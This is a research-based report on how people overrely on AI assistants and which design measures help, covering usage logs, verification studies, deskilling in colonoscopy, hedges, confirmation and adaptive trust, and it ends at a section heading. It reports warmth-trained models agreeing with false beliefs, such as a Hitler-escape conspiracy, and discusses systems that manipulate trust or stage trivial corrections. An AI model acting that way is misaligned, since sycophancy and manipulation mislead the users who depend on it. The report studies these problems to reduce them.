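Checking less can be reasonable. Someone who has checked 50 answers and found no errors has good evidence that the error rate is below about 6%, because at that rate there would be only about a 5% chance of 50 correct answers in a row. However, that evidence comes from a period when they gave full instructions. If they then give shorter instructions and the system fills the gaps from memory, the error rate may rise just after they have stopped checking.

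### When silence counts as a preference

Suppose someone often says "put the radio on" while cooking. They want the news half the time and music half the time, but the system plays the news by default. When they wanted music, they correct it only 20% of the time, because their hands are wet or the news is tolerable. After 100 requests, the log looks like this (the figures are invented):

| What they wanted | Requests | Logged as news | Logged as music |
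|---|---|---|---|
| News | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Music | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

Software that treats every uncorrected choice as correct will count 40 times when this person said nothing as preferences, and will estimate that they want the news 90% of the time.

The mistake also makes the system less likely to ask the question that would reveal it. In the earlier act-or-ask example, where a wrong action was only a small nuisance, acting without asking made sense when the system's confidence was above about 73%. With the same values here, the system should ask "news or music?" every time because the true probability is 50%, but it never asks because its estimate is 90%.

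The log can outweigh what the user says. Suppose an extractor fan drowns out part of a request, and the sounds that reach the microphone are four times as likely if the person asked for music as if they asked for the news. If the system started from even odds, it would calculate a 0.8 probability of music. Because it starts from the log, it calculates about 0.31 and plays the news.

Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. After 1,000 requests, the log would contain about 900 for news and 100 for music, and the software would assign higher confidence to the wrong figure. It can't infer the true preference from the number of corrections either, because someone who wants music 10% of the time and always corrects the mistake would produce the same log. To tell these two people apart, the system could ask which they want on ten randomly chosen occasions. The first person would choose music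 about five times and the second about once.

The person may also get used to the news and come to prefer it. The log would then be accurate, but partly because the default had changed what they wanted.

### Serving users and pleasing them

A system can adapt to serve users, by helping them get what they would want if they knew the relevant facts, or to please them, by giving responses they like more. A change that does one usually does the other, but not always. Suppose someone gives low ratings to long answers about their medication. The assistant could shorten them by cutting the repetition or by cutting the warning about alcohol. Both changes might improve its ratings, so a system that learns only from ratings can't distinguish which one served the user.

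In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the effects of making a model friendlier. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and had GPT-4o make them warmer without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten responses, then compared each with its original version on questions about medicine, trivia, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

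The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad, and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of a question about whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model corrected the claim, while the warm one replied that many people believe it and that declassified documents support it. The paper and the university also describe the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average and presumably refers to the worst-affected models or conditions.

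Warmth seems to be the cause. When the team trained three of the models on cold, blunt versions of the same conversations, they did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and maths, except for the smallest one, which got worse on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably have missed the problem.

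Nobody trained these models to agree with false beliefs. The paper suggests they may have learned to do so because people often soften the truth to be kind, and a model that learns a kind style from human writing also learns the softening.

The models in the study are now old, and companies may have better ways to make a model friendly. Instructing models to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect than training them. The study also changed each model's tone once, for all users, and didn't test how it would adapt to one person. But an assistant that adjusted its tone to the user's mood would probably be warmest when the user was sad, which is when the warm models did worst compared with the originals.

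### Do warmth and personal details make people check less?

Yazan and colleagues ran two experiments on how people respond to a warm chatbot. Both used typed text, so they are only indirect evidence about voice assistants and smart glasses.

In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them. Some got a neutral chatbot, and others got one that opened with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. A browser extension recorded the websites they visited, so the researchers didn't have to rely on people remembering whether they had checked the chatbot's answers.

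The warm style had no detectable effect on whether people checked or on how many questions they got right. But it roughly doubled the odds that they agreed with the chatbot when it was wrong (p = 0.030). Agreement could rise without a clear fall in accuracy because each question had three wrong options, and people who rejected the chatbot's answer sometimes picked another wrong one. The evidence for the effect on agreement is fairly weak, because the team tested several outcomes and the effect wasn't significant when the chatbot's right and wrong answers were analysed together.

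Personal habits mattered much more than the chatbot's style. 82 people visited a non-AI website for every one of the six questions, and 63 never visited one. Those who trusted chatbots more were much less likely to visit one. Visits didn't decline as the session went on, but it lasted only about 20 minutes, so it can't show what happens over a year.

Checking ordinary websites was not associated with more right answers, either, perhaps because the researchers had chosen questions with confusing search results.

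In the second experiment, Yazan and colleagues added personal details. They told 407 people that experts recommended setting aside a risk budget for a flood barrier in a fictional city. Participants decided whether to approve the budget, then chatted with an assistant that argued against the experts. The assistant used the same arguments with everyone, but in some groups it was warm, explained them in terms of the person's job or hobbies, or both.

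Neither warmth nor personal details had a detectable effect on people's decisions. Depending on the group, 54% to 60% of those who had approved the budget rejected it after the chat. The plain version reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth or personal details alone made the assistant about 7 points less persuasive on a 100-point scale, and using both made it no more persuasive than the plain version.

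These changes of mind don't count as overreliance, because the fictional case had no right answer. Every participant talked to an assistant, so the experiment can't show how many would have changed their minds without one. The personalisation was also quite obvious, because the assistant announced that it would base its explanation on the person's background, using details they had typed a few minutes earlier. A system that had learned someone's habits over a year without telling them might affect them differently.

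In both experiments, people rated even the neutral chatbot as fairly warm, so the comparison was between a fairly warm chatbot and a warmer one. The results give little reason to think that extra warmth stops people from checking. The increase in errors may be the bigger problem. If someone accepts 60% of wrong answers whatever the tone, a rise in the error rate from 20% to 27.4% would increase the errors they accept from 12 to about 16 in every 100 answers.

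### What overreliance looks like on a screen

In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of overreliance in how people use a mouse and keyboard. They asked 77 people to rank survival items, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen with help from a chatbot. The researchers had planted believable errors in the chatbot's answers, such as wrong admission prices, and measured how much these affected each person's final work.

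In the trip-planning task, people who overrelied more typically copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often a whole paragraph at a time. People who overrelied less copied and pasted one to three times, and sometimes edited the text afterwards. They also tended to read the task carefully before starting. In the ranking task, people who overrelied more went back to the chatbot's answer for each item, while others read the answer first and then ranked the items themselves.

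Some of these markers are almost the same as the outcome. Anyone who pastes a paragraph with a wrong price has accepted the error unless they edit it. Reading the task first is a more interesting sign because it happens before there is anything to copy.

A small group of people hesitated, asked the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its answer anyway. Their check relied on the same chatbot that had made the error, and the researchers had instructed it to defend its false claims. Ordinary chatbots sometimes admit a mistake when questioned, so asking a follow-up question may work better outside the lab. The findings are also correlations from 15-minute tasks, and most of the markers have no obvious equivalent when someone speaks to smart glasses.

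### Checking in real conversations

In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify how people replied to AI answers in 98,007 real conversations. In 368,644 cases, the user replied to a checkable claim or recommendation from the AI. In 28.7% of these cases, the user asked for evidence or confirmation, or disputed the answer.

Most of this questioning happened in a minority of conversations. Among conversations with at least five such exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned more than 70% of the answers. *The Decision to Verify* found a similar split between people who always checked and people who never did. But the same person may question an instruction for fixing their computer and accept a birthday poem without question. Conversations with a lot of questioning were more common for technical help (14.0%) than for writing (5.2%).

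The answers often gave users little to check. About 32% appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. Some links may be missing from the saved records.

The other 71.3% of replies aren't all cases of overreliance. Biswas and Lin counted a reply as accepting the answer if the user carried on without visibly questioning it, even if they had checked it in another browser tab. As with the radio, silence doesn't necessarily mean agreement. The logs also don't show whether the answer was right or whether the user acted on it, and the analysis leaves out answers that got no reply. The study compares conversations rather than following individuals over months, so it can't show whether people check less as they get used to a system.

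### What incident reports add

Incident reports show harm better than conversation logs do. In the paper on measuring overreliance discussed earlier, Ibrahim and colleagues gave three language models the titles and descriptions of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near misses. They counted an incident as overreliance only if all three models labelled it that way, which left 147 incidents, or 11%.

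The models' labels are rough. One of the researchers labelled a sample of 100 incidents without seeing the models' labels, and agreed with them on 78, but rejected about 30% of the incidents that the models had labelled as overreliance. Ibrahim and colleagues consider the labels accurate enough to describe trends but not to support stronger claims.

Even perfect labels wouldn't show how common overreliance is. The database includes only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A lawyer who cites an invented case in court may end up in the news, but someone who misses a train because of a wrong answer probably won't. The reports also don't include the number of people who used the same system without harm. If the number of users doubles, the number of incidents will probably rise even if everyone is as careful as before.

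### Do people lose skills?

People who use AI for a task get less practice doing it alone. Colonoscopy is a useful test case because doctors repeat the procedure many times and hospitals record what they find. Doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI software can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues at four centres in Poland. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies, all done without AI by 19 experienced doctors, from the three months before and the three months after their centres introduced AI. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of the colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4% after it.

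Becoming used to AI is only one possible explanation. Budzyń and colleagues didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the two periods fell at different times of year. The patients may also have differed. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for patients with a higher risk of adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The study adjusted for some differences but couldn't rule out all of them.

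A later trial in Norway didn't find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The trial measured how often doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, which is related to how often they find adenomas but not the same.

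| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Once it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. For the inexperienced doctors, the apparent rise from 31.9% to 36.3% almost disappeared when the team adjusted for which doctor did each colonoscopy.

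The trial is reassuring but doesn't settle the question. The results for experienced doctors are compatible with a fall to about 23%. All the doctors went through the three phases in the same order, so the inexperienced ones may have improved with practice, which might have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The doctors in the trial presumably also knew that they would have to work without AI again, which may have kept them more alert than doctors who expect to have it permanently.

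Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested a more everyday skill, judging whether pairs of headlines and pictures were real or fake. Over four weeks, 67 people judged pairs, discussed their answers with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right one, then judged new pairs alone. People were 21% more accurate with the chatbot's help. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on the new pairs was 15.3% lower than at the start, mainly because they did worse on the fakes.

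The study also measured people's unaided accuracy before each conversation with the chatbot, and this didn't change significantly. If they had lost a skill, their accuracy should have fallen both before and after the conversations. A decline that appears only after a conversation could come from tiredness, or from a temporary habit of waiting for the chatbot's opinion. Everyone in the study used the chatbot, so there was no comparison group to show whether the later pairs were harder. Each test had only four new pairs, so one mistake lowered a person's score by 25 percentage points.

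MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes the researchers' distinction between AI as a "coach" and as a "crutch". When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do better later without it, though they could be slower at the time. Direct answers seemed more likely to make people depend on it. But the researchers didn't randomly assign people to a coach or a crutch, and people who were more eager to learn may have had different conversations.

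The team also classed a fifth of the participants as gradually moving from judging for themselves to passively accepting the chatbot's guidance. This is some of the most direct evidence that people check less as they keep using a system, but it covers only about 13 people over one month. Roughly a quarter of participants felt they were improving while their performance got worse, which gave them no reason to think they needed more practice.

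### When does losing a skill matter?

Losing a skill isn't always harmful. Someone who forgets how long rice takes can read the packet. Calculators have made many people slower at mental arithmetic, and few of them mind. Ibrahim and colleagues argue in their paper on overreliance that calculators are very reliable and replace a narrow skill, while language models make mistakes and people use them for much broader skills such as writing and critical thinking.

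We can roughly compare the benefit of a system with the loss of a skill that people need only when the system is unavailable. Suppose AI is unavailable for 5% of colonoscopies, and doctors who are used to it find adenomas in 6 percentage points fewer patients when they work without it. Averaged over all patients, the loss is 0.3 points. The AI makes up for this if it improves detection by more than about 0.32 points in the other 95%. If it is unavailable 30% of the time, it has to improve detection by about 2.6 points. The experienced doctors in Norway got no detectable benefit from AI, so doctors like them would have no gain to offset any loss of skill.

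Patients who come in when the system is down get worse care than they would have before it was introduced, and an average can hide this. Sudden failures are harder to deal with than planned outages. A doctor who knows the software is off can take more time, but a driver has no extra time when steering guidance stops on a bend.

People may also need the skill while the system is working, to notice its mistakes. A doctor who has become worse at spotting polyps may miss those the software fails to mark. Someone who has never learned their way around a city will struggle to tell when their glasses are sending them the wrong way.

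This makes overreliance harder to measure, because someone who loses the skill may also lose the ability to check the system's output. They will accept more errors, but fewer of those errors will count as overreliance, so the measured rate could fall while the harm increases.

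## Design measures against misplaced trust

The right remedy depends on what went wrong. The assistant may misread the request and book a table for the wrong Friday. It may give the wrong closing time in a confident voice, leaving the user with no warning. Or the user may doubt an answer about a medicine but not check it against the leaflet in their hand.

| Problem | Measures | Main cost to the user |
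|---|---|---|
| The system misreads the request | Read-back, confirmation, undo, clarifying questions | Interruptions |
| The user is too confident in the result | Hedges, sources, explanations, corrections | Longer answers that people may like less |
| The user doesn't check | Pauses, asking for the user's own answer first, help that adapts to trust | Time and mental effort |

A measure that helps with one problem can make another worse, as clarifying questions seem to do.

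### Read-back and undo

In a read-back, the system states its interpretation of a request, much as pilots repeat instructions from air traffic control. The read-back needs to include what the system inferred, not just the user's words. For example, "Turning off the bedroom heater" would alert a wearer who meant the living room heater, while "Turning that off" would show only that the glasses recognized the words correctly.

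The system can either say which heater it has chosen while it acts, or ask first and wait for an answer. Saying it takes only a couple of seconds, but the user has to be listening and object in time. Asking is safer, but it interrupts every request, and people can easily say "yes" out of habit. A question like "Bedroom or living room?" is harder to answer without thinking, but the system can only ask it if it has identified both heaters as possible matches.

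Undo lets the system act at once, so the user only has to step in on the rare occasions when it is wrong. However, the user has to notice the mistake first. That's easy when a screen shows a deleted file disappearing and hard when glasses only say "done", so undo without a screen depends on the system saying clearly what it did. "Undo that" can also be ambiguous. If an agent has moved a meeting, emailed four people and cancelled a taxi, "that" could mean the last step or all of them.

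When an action can't be undone, a delay can give the user time to cancel it first. For example, an assistant could hold a dictated message for 20 seconds before sending it. This wouldn't work for urgent messages, such as one saying that someone is choking.

### Confirmation fatigue

Asking for confirmation before every action is a limited safeguard, because people who have approved 99 correct actions may not listen carefully to the hundredth question.

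Asking users to confirm more actions can make an agent less safe as well as more annoying, because users tire and pay less attention. Suppose, using invented figures, that an agent takes 100 actions a day, of which 2 are irreversible, and gets 2% of each kind wrong. An irreversible mistake does 100 units of harm and a reversible one does 1. If the agent asks the user to confirm every action, the tired user catches 30% of the mistakes, and the rest do an average of about 4.2 units of harm a day. If it asks only about the two irreversible actions, the user catches 90% of those mistakes. All the reversible mistakes get through, but the total harm falls to about 2.4 units a day, with 98 fewer questions. The result depends on how much attention the user loses when asked about everything.

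The act-or-ask calculation implies that a system should ask more readily when a mistake would do more harm. A simple version is to act silently on trivial requests, state its interpretation of ordinary ones, and require the user's answer before doing anything irreversible. Some products have rules like this. For example, OpenAI's dots need the user's approval for every payment.

A model that misreads a request may also misjudge its stakes. If it mistakes a folder's contents for junk, it will also conclude that deleting the folder is harmless. Developers can avoid this by requiring confirmation based on the type of action, so that the system asks before every permanent deletion, whatever the model has inferred. Fixed rules are cruder, though, because they would treat all heaters alike, including the one that stops the pipes from freezing. They can also miss harm that builds up, such as forty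 £5 purchases that each fall below the per-purchase limit, so a spending rule needs a daily limit too.

A spoken "yes" may be meant for someone else, so glasses could state an irreversible action aloud and require a press on the frame.

### Clarifying questions

A system uses clarifying questions to get information missing from a user's request, such as whether they would rather fit a new lock themselves or pay someone to do it. The answer should help the system give a better recommendation, but people may also take the question as a sign that the system has understood everything else.

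Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested clarifying questions with 180 people who used a text chatbot for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or planning a trip. Half of them answered two such questions before each recommendation. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement. For example, when a user needed a lock within a week and wanted to fit it themselves, the chatbot recommended one they could fit but that would take two weeks to arrive.

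| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reading the recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Named the error when there was one | 38% | 30% (not a significant difference) |

People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, but their general trust in the assistant didn't differ significantly. Here again, reliance changed without a detectable change in trust.

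The rise from 39% to 52% probably overstates how many more errors people missed. When the chatbot asked no questions, it picked the user's preferences at random, so some people will have rejected a faulty recommendation because they disliked it, without seeing the fault. Better evidence comes from within the group that answered questions, who named 37% of the errors in parts of the recommendation the chatbot hadn't asked about, but only 23% of those in parts it had asked about. Answering a question about the lock's installation seems to have made people less careful about the installation date.

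Clarifying questions can still be worth asking, because they should reduce the number of faulty recommendations. If people accept 52% of faulty recommendations instead of 39%, the questions have to prevent a quarter of the faulty ones (1 − 39/52) to keep the number accepted the same. The questions may well prevent more when a request is vague. People also asked for fewer changes to suit their preferences, a benefit this calculation doesn't include.

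Zheng and colleagues suggest that systems should run extra checks on the parts they have asked about. This seems especially useful for voice, because someone using earphones would have to remember both the requirements and the recommendation. Participants in the study had the two side by side on screen and still missed many errors.

### Saying "I'm not sure"

A hedge is a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" that warns of a possible error. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested hedges with 404 people who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was wrong half the time, and everyone could look things up elsewhere. In two groups, half the AI's answers contained a hedge, either in the first person or in an impersonal form such as "it's not clear, but".

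| | No hedges | First-person hedges | Impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | – |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Desire to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

First-person hedges significantly reduced agreement with the AI and improved accuracy, but they also made people less keen to use the system. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that weren't significant. The AI was no more accurate than chance, so it isn't surprising that even with hedges, people did no better than those who had no AI.

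The researchers assigned the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. The hedges still worked, seemingly by making people look things up. People in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the hedged answers and 23% of the others. When an answer was wrong but had no hedge, they got 44% of the questions right, compared with 33% in the group that never saw a hedge.

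Random hedges would be much less useful in a more accurate system. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, nearly all random hedges would prompt people to check a correct answer, and people would probably learn to ignore them. Hedges need to appear more often when the system is wrong than when it is right.

How a system words its confidence also affects how much people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people who saw only an answer's opening phrase relied on the answer 4% of the time when the phrase was "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it was "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it was "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, review research in which people took "possible" to mean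 anything from a 17% to an 89% chance. Stating confidence as a percentage is clearer, but it can suggest more precision than the system has.

Hedges also work differently in different languages. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese, and tested them in both that language and English. Participants saw trivia questions with the start of an AI's answer, and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. On average, they relied on about 65% of confidently worded answers, ranging from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese. The models hedged more in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more likely to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese. A company that translates its English hedges word for word may therefore weaken the warning.

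The word "overrely" in the title is harder to justify. GPT-4o's confidently worded answers were right about 85% of the time, so relying on 65% of such answers isn't obviously too much. The error rates also came from exam questions, while the reliance rates came from geography trivia. Rathi and colleagues cite a more worrying finding from earlier work, that people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones, so an assistant that doesn't express its confidence may sound very confident.

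### Hedging aloud

A written hedge stays next to the answer while the reader decides what to do, but a spoken one lasts about a second, usually comes before the fact it qualifies, and is easy to miss in traffic. Someone who asks about a shop's hours and hears "I think six o'clock" may remember the time but forget the "I think" before they arrive.

An assistant could end a spoken answer with a specific warning, such as "it closes at six, but I couldn't find the holiday hours", so that the wearer knows what to check. It could also repeat the warning when it matters, for example when the wearer sets off for the shop at half past five.

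Speech can't mark individual doubtful words as a screen can, but this may not matter much. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared four versions of an interface that differed in how finely they showed uncertainty, from single tokens to the whole answer. People's confidence in the model's answers didn't differ significantly between the versions.

Voice systems might use tone to signal uncertainty. People often slow down, pause or raise their pitch when they are unsure, and a voice model could do the same without making its answer much longer. A confident tone, by contrast, could undermine the words "I'm not sure". But hesitation is informative only if the system hesitates more often when it is wrong, and listeners may mistake it for a poor connection. To test whether hesitation helps, researchers could give people the same answers in a flat voice and in one whose hesitation matches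 the system's error rate, then compare how many wrong answers they accept.

### Sources and explanations

Explanations are a risky remedy because they can increase reliance on wrong answers as well as right ones, as an experiment mentioned earlier found. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, note that clickable sources did better in the same experiment, helping people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. When answers came without an explanation, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 78% to 68%. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) found that the length of an explanation also affects people's confidence in an answer, so adding reasons to an answer may change how persuasive it is without changing its accuracy.

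A listener can't click on a spoken source, and hearing "according to the manufacturer" may even increase their confidence without making the answer easier to check. Smart glasses can sometimes direct the wearer to evidence that is already in view. In the pharmacy, they could say "look at the warning on the left side of the box", and the wearer could read it in a few seconds. For anything out of view, they could send the relevant passage to the wearer's phone.

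### When a chatbot corrects itself

A system can also reduce unwarranted confidence by admitting a mistake. In *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (Sen and Lee, 2026), 120 people chatted with a friendly bot called Drew, which made a false health claim, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, either Drew itself, a separate "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim.

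All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. But people who heard the correction from Drew rated its trustworthiness at 5.59 out of 7, compared with 4.79 for those who got it from the expert and 4.76 for those who got it from the web page. They also rated Drew's expertise higher.

People rated Drew's credibility only once, at the end, so this doesn't show that making and correcting a mistake increased it. The correction may instead have limited how much credibility Drew lost by making the mistake. Some people did say that the correction made them trust Drew more.

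It is doubtful that Drew deserved the higher rating. The researchers wrote both the error and the correction, and people in all three groups talked to a bot with the same abilities. In ordinary use, a correction is some evidence that a system can find its own mistakes, but also that it makes them. Suppose one assistant makes 10 errors in 100 answers and corrects 5, while another makes 2 and corrects none. The first leaves 5 errors uncorrected and the second leaves 2, but a user who never checks the answers will see 5 corrections from the first and none from the second, and might well trust the first more.

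Companies could also exploit this effect by designing a bot to correct trivial slips so that it seems honest. One participant said that a small piece of misinformation made the bot feel more real. Corrections are still useful because they remove false beliefs. But users would benefit more from knowing how many errors a system fails to correct, which they can't learn from the corrections.

A voice assistant has to interrupt to correct itself, because the user won't scroll back. If it said that a pharmacy closes at six when it actually closes at five, the correction is worth an interruption only while the user still has time to get there.

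### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means adding a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion, such as making them wait for it or ask to see it. Buçinca and colleagues tested several such steps in 2021. According to Welzel and Vincent's summary, the steps reduced overreliance but often made the system less usable and less satisfying.

Welzel and Vincent tried a gentler approach for writing, an editor with bars that move as a draft becomes more or less similar to AI text the writer has consulted. The four students who tested it said it made them more aware of how much they were borrowing. One tried to lower the bars, while another took them to mean there was room to rely on the AI more.

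Four students are too few to show that the editor improves writing. Similarity also isn't the same as overreliance. Someone can copy a true sentence, or carefully reword a false one and lower the similarity bars without fixing the mistake. The editor may be more useful for people who want their work to sound like them than for people who want it to be correct.

On a device without a screen, the simplest forcing step is to ask the user a question. A language tutor could ask "What do you think it means?" before translating a word, and glasses with a display could show the same prompt beside a sign. This makes sense when the user knows enough to have a view, but asking tourists to guess the platform for their train would waste their time.

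### Adapting to the user's trust

People would face fewer of these steps if a system could use them only when someone was likely to make a mistake. In *Adjust for Trust*, members of the public answered science questions and doctors made diagnoses from written cases. Each person worked through 30 problems with AI advice. After each problem, they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

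When people initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it correlated strongly with how often they switched to its answer (0.80 to 0.95). Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

These correlations look far stronger than the weak or moderate ones in other studies of trust and reliance, partly because the researchers grouped the decisions by trust level and correlated the group averages. This removes most of the variation between individual decisions, so trust can predict the averages well and still be a poor guide to whether one person will accept one answer.

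The system then used these ratings. When trust was below 5, it gave reasons why its answer might be right. When trust was above 8, it gave reasons why its answer might be wrong. These explanations reduced inappropriate reliance, the sum of the rates of overreliance and underreliance, by up to 38%. In a test with a real language model, Llama 3.1, the results at these moments of low or high trust were:

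| | No adaptation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Accepted wrong advice when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |
| Final decision was correct | 58.4% | 67.8% |

A ten-second pause also reduced overreliance when trust was high. Showing "AI is thinking..." before the advice was meant to help people with low trust, but it made little difference.

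The results are promising, but each group had only 20 to 30 people. The 38% and the figures in the table cover only moments when trust was low or high. Because the explanations could affect who reached those levels, the groups may not have been alike by then. Across all the decisions in which people initially disagreed with the AI, adaptive explanations still helped in almost all cases, but generally by less. The bigger problem is measuring trust in practice, since few users would rate it after every answer and the researchers' attempts to estimate it from people's behaviour worked poorly, with correlations of 0.25 to 0.51. People in the study also learned at once whether each answer was right, which users of a voice assistant often don't.

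A voice assistant would need several seconds to speak each counter-argument, and ten seconds of silence would sound like a lost connection. It could instead give one reason it might be wrong, such as that the label was partly hidden. A robot arm or a steering wheel could signal doubt by applying less force, though people may not interpret it that way.

### Does friction defeat the purpose?

The main objection to these measures is that they slow down voice assistants and smart glasses, which people use because they are quick. If an assistant saves 20 seconds per request and then makes the user wait 10, half the time saved is lost. People with their hands full, or who can't easily type, lose the most, because they may have no other convenient way to do the task.

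This is a good argument against adding friction everywhere. But if the assistant pauses on only 5 requests in 100, the user loses 50 of the 2,000 seconds saved, or 2.5%. Selective friction may also work better. In *Adjust for Trust*, explanations shown every time generally helped less than those shown only when trust was low or high, and sometimes people did worse with constant explanations than with none. This fits the idea that people start to ignore a warning they see constantly.

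The objection is stronger when the user has no way to check the answer. Participants in these experiments could search the web or had already worked out their own answer, so they could use a pause to compare it with the system's. Someone who asks their glasses to translate an unfamiliar script gains nothing from thinking about the translation for ten seconds. To help them, the system needs to be more accurate or offer another source.

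First-person hedges also create a commercial problem, because they made people less keen to use the AI even though people answered more questions correctly with them. A company that uses hedges could lose customers to a rival whose AI never hedges, and those customers would then lose the protection. Microsoft's design guidance recommends first-person hedges but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, and advises developers to test them with users. These tests should measure how many of the AI's errors people accept as well as how much they like the product.

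### Is managing trust a form of manipulation?

A system that estimates how much someone trusts it, and changes what it says to make them more or less accepting, sounds like the adaptive salesman that Rosenberg worries about. Their methods are nearly the same, but they differ in their goals and in whether what they say is true.

A useful test of a design measure is whether it would still work if the user knew about it. A true reason to doubt an answer is still a reason after the user learns why the system offered it. The "AI is thinking..." message fails this test because its intended effect depended on users believing that the AI was doing extra thinking, when it was not.

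A selection of reasons can mislead even when each reason is true. A system that gives only supporting reasons to sceptics and only opposing reasons to enthusiasts decides what each of them should do, and it may be wrong, since high trust is reasonable if the AI is much better than the user at the task. A doctor who stresses the risks of an operation to an overconfident patient does something similar, but the patient can ask for the other side. Users of an adaptive assistant should be able to do the same, so they need to know that it is adapting. *Adjust for Trust* also recommends telling users that the system models their trust.

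Even with disclosure, a firm that earns money whenever people accept a suggestion has a reason to work hard to reduce underreliance and ignore overreliance, and it could call this "calibrating trust". Outside testers could detect this by measuring how often people accept right and wrong suggestions, with and without the adaptation. If people accept more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones, the adaptation is helping them. If they accept more of both, it may be doing little more than promoting the suggestions.

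## Responsibility for harm when a person and an AI act together

Design measures can't prevent every mistake, so people sometimes have to decide who should be held responsible for an injury. Suppose a man with limited use of his arms is in a café, using a joystick to steer a robot arm towards the cup on his right. The software wrongly predicts that he wants the cup on his left. Because the software has 70% of the control, the arm moves left and knocks over a pot of hot tea, which scalds a waiter.

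### Four senses of responsibility

People who argue about who was responsible may be using the word in different senses. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) mention four in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*.

| Sense | Meaning | In the café |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | Contributing to what happened | The man, the software and whoever put the teapot there all contributed |
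| Moral | Deserving blame | Perhaps a manager at the maker who knew the arm often guessed wrong and sold it anyway |
| Role | Having a duty because of one's position | The maker has to test the arm, and the technician who fits it has to set a safe speed |
| Legal | Having to pay compensation or face punishment | A court may order the maker to pay the waiter even if nobody was careless |

The arm may have caused the waiter's injury, but that doesn't help him find out who will pay for his treatment.

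### How inferred intent strains control and knowledge

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gives the usual conditions for blaming someone. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between suitable alternatives. This is why "I didn't know the pot was hot" and "somebody pushed my elbow" can both be good excuses.

The man in the café had some control, but not enough to move the arm to the right. He might instinctively let go of the joystick, but in a simple blending system this would make the arm move left faster, because his push was slowing it down. A designer can avoid this by making the arm move only while the user is steering. A stop button would also help, if he could reach it in time.

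Another problem is that nobody had all the relevant facts at the time. People normally know what they are trying to do, but this movement also depended on the software's guess about what he wanted, and he couldn't see that guess until the arm moved. The maker's engineers knew how the software makes its guesses, but not which cup he wanted.

Inferred intent can also mislead investigators. A log entry such as "goal: left cup" records the software's estimate of what the man wanted. If that estimate was wrong, an investigator who read it as his actual goal would blame him for the software's mistake.

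### The responsibility gap

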